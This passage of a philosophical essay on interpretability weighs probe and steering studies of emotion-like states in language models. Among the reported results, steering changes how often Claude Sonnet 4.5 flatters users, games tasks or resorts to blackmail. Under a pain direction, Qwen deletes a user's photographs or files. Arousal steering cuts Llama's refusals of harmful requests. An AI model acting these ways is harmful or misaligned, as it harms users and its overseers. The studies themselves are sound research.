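With α at 0.5, activations of (2, 5) become (3.5, 5), and all later layers work with the new numbers.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, people's coats can tell you the season, but changing their coats wouldn't change it. Steering tests whether changing the activations also changes the behaviour.

### Directions for valence and arousal

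Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed a direction for each of 27 emotions by subtracting a model's average activations for neutral texts from its average for emotional ones. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and combined the main components of the emotion directions into two axes that matched the ratings as closely as possible. In Llama 3.1-8B, the emotions' positions on these axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Two other models gave similar results.

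A close fit to 27 points is weak evidence when researchers can combine several components to get it. Sun and colleagues also placed 44,728 English words on the two axes and compared the words' positions with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks.

They then steered Llama while it continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. A program trained on human ratings scored the results for valence and arousal from 1 to 5.

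| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the arousal axis changed the intensity of the text without making it more or less pleasant, but steering towards pleasantness raised arousal about as much as steering towards arousal did. Sun and colleagues point out that people generally rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language.

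It might seem that Russell's axes have now proved better than Watson and Tellegen's, which lie at 45 degrees to them. But the regression that Sun and colleagues used is linear in the ratings. If it yields the direction wᵥ for valence and wₐ for arousal, then for positive activation it must yield

(wₐ + wᵥ) / √2

This direction lies in the same plane. Researchers who started with Watson and Tellegen's ratings would have found the same plane and drawn different axes on it. The effects of steering don't clearly support one pair of axes over the other either. Steering towards arousal fits Russell's scheme, because only arousal changed. Steering towards pleasantness raised positive activation by (0.49 + 0.75)/√2, or 0.88, and lowered negative activation by only 0.18, which looks more like movement along one of Watson and Tellegen's axes.

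In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used probes to map emotions. They asked three models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and trained a probe to separate each pair of emotions. The better a probe could tell two emotions apart, the further apart Choi and Weber placed those emotions on the map. They then rotated and rescaled the map to fit people's valence and arousal ratings of the emotion words, and repeated this with shuffled labels to measure the fit expected by chance. The real map fitted significantly better than the shuffled versions in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

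The maps were shaped like a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. This is good evidence that the models' activations reflect how people arrange emotions. But the method rotates each map to fit, so the maps would match Watson and Tellegen's axes equally well. The maps also leave a lot out, because they have only two dimensions, and by one measure the differences between the emotions in Gemma were spread over about 17.

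Choi and Weber cite *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also organised by valence and arousal. Steering the model with these representations changed its behaviour, including how often it flattered users, gamed its tasks or resorted to blackmail.

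### Choices that the text can't explain

Steering usually changes what a model writes, so its later behaviour may only be a response to its own words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They told an unsteered model that it was in one of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and asked it to describe its present experience there, six times for each zone. They then had the model process the finished text again, adding a direction for positive or negative valence only during the turns about one of the zones. With the steering off again, they asked the model which zone it would continue in.

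The model saw the same words in every condition. Only its cache differed, meaning the intermediate results that it had stored while processing them. Berg and Kaiser measured the effect on the choice with the margin

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

A margin of 0.69 means that the model is twice as likely to name the steered zone. In five of seven open models, the margin rose as the steering became more positive. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid, so the steering hadn't just drawn attention to one zone. Directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects in these five models.

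The best evidence for the realist is that the steering influenced what the model did next, even though nobody could tell from the transcript which zone the researchers had steered. Some facts about a model's condition are therefore in its activations and not in its text.

It is less clear what the state is, or whose it is. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages in three of the models' transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering during her visits affected the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits had. It also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence attaches mainly to the zone. The model's activations may therefore represent something closer to "Zone K7 is a good place" than to "I felt good in Zone K7".

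One of the models, OLMo-2-32B, also tended to end negative steering when it could. Berg and Kaiser gave it a tool that would clear an unexplained "adjustment" from its next response. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with about 7 per cent under steering in random directions and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. On one turn, it used the tool while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

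### A pain direction that models don't report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models can report an injected state. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and harmless bodily sensations. Ferrara steered three open models by adding this direction while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a change without emotion, and no change. Text altered by the steering might reveal the state, so as a control, Ferrara had the models reread the conversation and answer the same question without steering.

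The models almost never named the pain, no matter how Ferrara worded the question. The table compares four ways of detecting the state in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking the model what had changed | It named pain in none of 1,440 trials |
| Training a probe on its activations | The probe told pain from sadness almost perfectly |
| Having an unsteered model judge the answers written under the strongest steering | It called 20% of them pain and 48% sadness |
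| Offering a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a lamp | The model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials, against 29% under a sadness direction |

In the first row, the steering had stopped before the model wrote its report. Leaving it on made little difference at ordinary strength, where no model named pain more than 1.9 per cent of the time. At the highest strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 38 per cent of its reports. But it also found pain in 38 per cent of neutral passages that it treated as someone else's writing, so the steering seems to have biased all its judgements of emotion.

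The models could learn to report the state. After Ferrara trained a small set of extra weights on 80 tasks, the 7B and 8B models named the injected condition correctly in all 40 new tasks. Their earlier failure to report it was therefore not due to a lack of information.

A realist can accept all this, because people can be angry and sincerely deny it, and a system can likewise be in a state that it fails to report. The results are a problem for anyone who uses self-reports to find the ground truth, and they also raise doubts about whether "pain" is the right name for what Ferrara injected. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with the pain direction injected at ordinary strength, nine out of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions in the experiment mentioned physical pain. Someone who knew only these effects would probably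 have called it a self-reproach direction.

### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard reject the third premise for goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points from two clouds, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

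The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A network that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2 does the same as one that multiplies it by 1 and then by 6, though the two share no weights. More generally, if a linear network applies a matrix W₁ and then a matrix W₂, one can insert any invertible matrix A without changing the result:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, the probes may have failed because they read the weight matrices separately. Multiplying the matrices together, or running the networks on a few points, would reveal much more about what they had learned.

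Probes of language models also read activations, not weights, and usually compare activations within a single model, where each number has the same position for every text. Sorting points is a goal only in a very weak sense, since the networks don't act on anything. The experiment does illustrate that one network's pattern may be useless for reading another. Berg and Kaiser had to construct a separate valence direction for each of their seven models. The third premise should therefore be that each model has some pattern that is the state, not that all models share one.

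Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a system's goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse could be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. In a world where the yellow things were lemons, the same brain activity might amount to looking for lemons. If so, activations alone don't determine the goal, but activations and surroundings together still could, without an observer.

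### Labels that come from observers

A more serious objection to the third premise is that a probe learns from labels, and the labels come from observers. Suppose Ines and Karl each label a thousand chatbot replies as calm or agitated, Ines by the punctuation and Karl by the pace of the sentences, and each train a probe on the same activations. Both probes could predict their owner's labels for new replies almost perfectly, yet Ines's would classify the budget reply as agitated and Karl's would classify it as calm. Ines and Karl would be using the word "arousal" for different patterns in the same activations.

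Friedman and Duede describe real cases of this problem. Researchers trained a language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and looked for a representation of the board. They got very different results depending on whether they labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". Labels for truth are also ambiguous. Among simple factual statements, the true ones are largely the ones that experts believe, so a probe trained to detect truth might detect expert opinion instead.

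Labels can mislead a probe even if they are all correct. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason, which is that models have two directions related to truth. Suppose that true statements add a vector g to the activations and false ones subtract it. A second vector q behaves like g for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2, the scores for true statements are

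affirmative: (g + q)·(g + q) = 1 + 4 = 5

negated: (g + q)·(g − q) = 1 − 4 = −3

The probe would correctly classify "China is bigger than the Vatican" as true but misclassify "China is not smaller than the Vatican" as false. The researchers could not have predicted this error from the affirmative statements alone.

The emotion studies also depend on choices of this kind. Choi and Weber trained their probes only on comments for which the model had chosen the same emotion as the human raters. Gemma's choice matched the raters' for about 19 per cent of comments and Mistral's for about 14 per cent, so the maps show how the models arrange emotions in the minority of cases where they agree with people. When Sun and colleagues replaced the models' own ratings of the emotion words with people's ratings, the valence axis turned by less than 26 degrees, but the arousal axis turned by up to 49 degrees.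 Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so the two arousal axes clearly have something in common, but the axis's exact direction depends on who supplied the ratings.

In another experiment, Ferrara trained models to report six states, including pain and fear but not sadness, and then injected sadness. Qwen2.5-7B reported it as pain in every trial, and Llama did so in 80 per cent. Anyone relying on these reports would have concluded that the models were in pain, when the training had never given them a label for sadness.

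### What steering can settle

Steering overcomes part of this objection because its effects don't depend on the label being right. When Ferrara added the pain direction, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs more often, and a different label wouldn't have changed that. Ines and Karl could use the same method to compare their probes. If reducing activity along Ines's direction only removed exclamation marks, while reducing it along Karl's also made the chatbot recheck entries before deleting them, Karl's direction would be the better candidate for an inner state of agitation.

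Observers still choose which directions to test and often how to score the results. The program that scored Sun and colleagues' steered texts was trained on human ratings. Berg and Kaiser's choice margin avoids this problem because it comes from the model's probabilities for two meaningless names.

Steering can also change a model's behaviour in an unexpected way. Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama towards high arousal lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 86.5 to 59.5 per cent, and that steering it towards low arousal raised the rate to 93.5 per cent. They propose an explanation they call lexical mediation, which is simpler than supposing that excitement makes the model reckless. Llama's refusals usually contain "I can't", while many of its helpful answers begin with "Here". These words lie in different parts of the valence-arousal plane, so steering changes how likely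 each is, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening.

To test this, Sun and colleagues fixed the scores of 21 such tokens at their initial values while the model wrote. Even without steering, refusals fell from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while fixing 21 random tokens had no effect. The words clearly matter, though the researchers don't claim that they are the only route. If they are the main one, the arousal axis may affect refusals because of which words lie along it rather than because the model is in anything like an agitated state. Berg and Kaiser's results are harder to explain this way, since no word in the transcript changed.

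Strong steering can also disrupt a model. At the highest strengths that Sun and colleagues used, 29 to 71 per cent of replies under arousal steering fell outside the model's normal range of output. In one of Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that offered relief but deleted the user's files, or one that did nothing. Under the pain direction, it pressed the relief button in 67 per cent of trials when that button was described first, but in only 9 per cent when it was described second. Much of the apparent desire for relief was therefore a tendency to pick the first option. Researchers can detect such effects if they think to compare the results with those from random directions and to test both orders of the options.

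### Why behaviour still matters

Even if researchers find a pattern that a probe can read and that reliably affects what a model does, they still have to say what makes it a belief or a fear. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't do this without studying behaviour in many different situations.

Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A treasurer may plan the fair on the assumption that it will rain, without believing that it will. Both attitudes guide what she does and fit with her other plans. But the belief should change when the forecast changes, while the acceptance can also change with the stakes, for instance if hiring a tent becomes too expensive. If a probe shows that the chatbot represents "the hall hire is in there twice" as true, the chatbot might either believe it or accept it.

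To tell which, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes. They could give the chatbot a second invoice for the hall, or tell it that nobody could undo a wrong deletion, and record its activations as well as its replies in each case. Probes could still help with such tests, but Friedman and Duede's argument shows that a probe trained on one set of labelled sentences can't identify a belief by itself.

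Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training and found that the valence direction was almost identical in all of them. But steering along it hardly affected the base model's choice between zones. The effect grew mainly during preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. If having a preference includes being inclined to choose accordingly, the direction alone can't be a preference, because the base model has the direction without the inclination.

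The realist can reply that the state is the pattern together with its usual causes and effects, which are also facts about the model and are the same for every observer. This reply seems right, but it changes the third premise. Before researchers can look for the state, someone has to say which causes and effects make a pattern count as fear, doubt or agitation, and people learned what those words mean from behaviour.

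Internal evidence can outweigh behaviour in a particular case, as Lewis's defective calculator illustrates. Researchers might establish that a pattern of activations usually makes a chatbot hedge, recheck its work and decline bets. If they then found this pattern in a chatbot instructed never to hedge, while it was writing "I know the hall hire is in there twice", the activations would be better evidence of doubt than the sentence would be of certainty.
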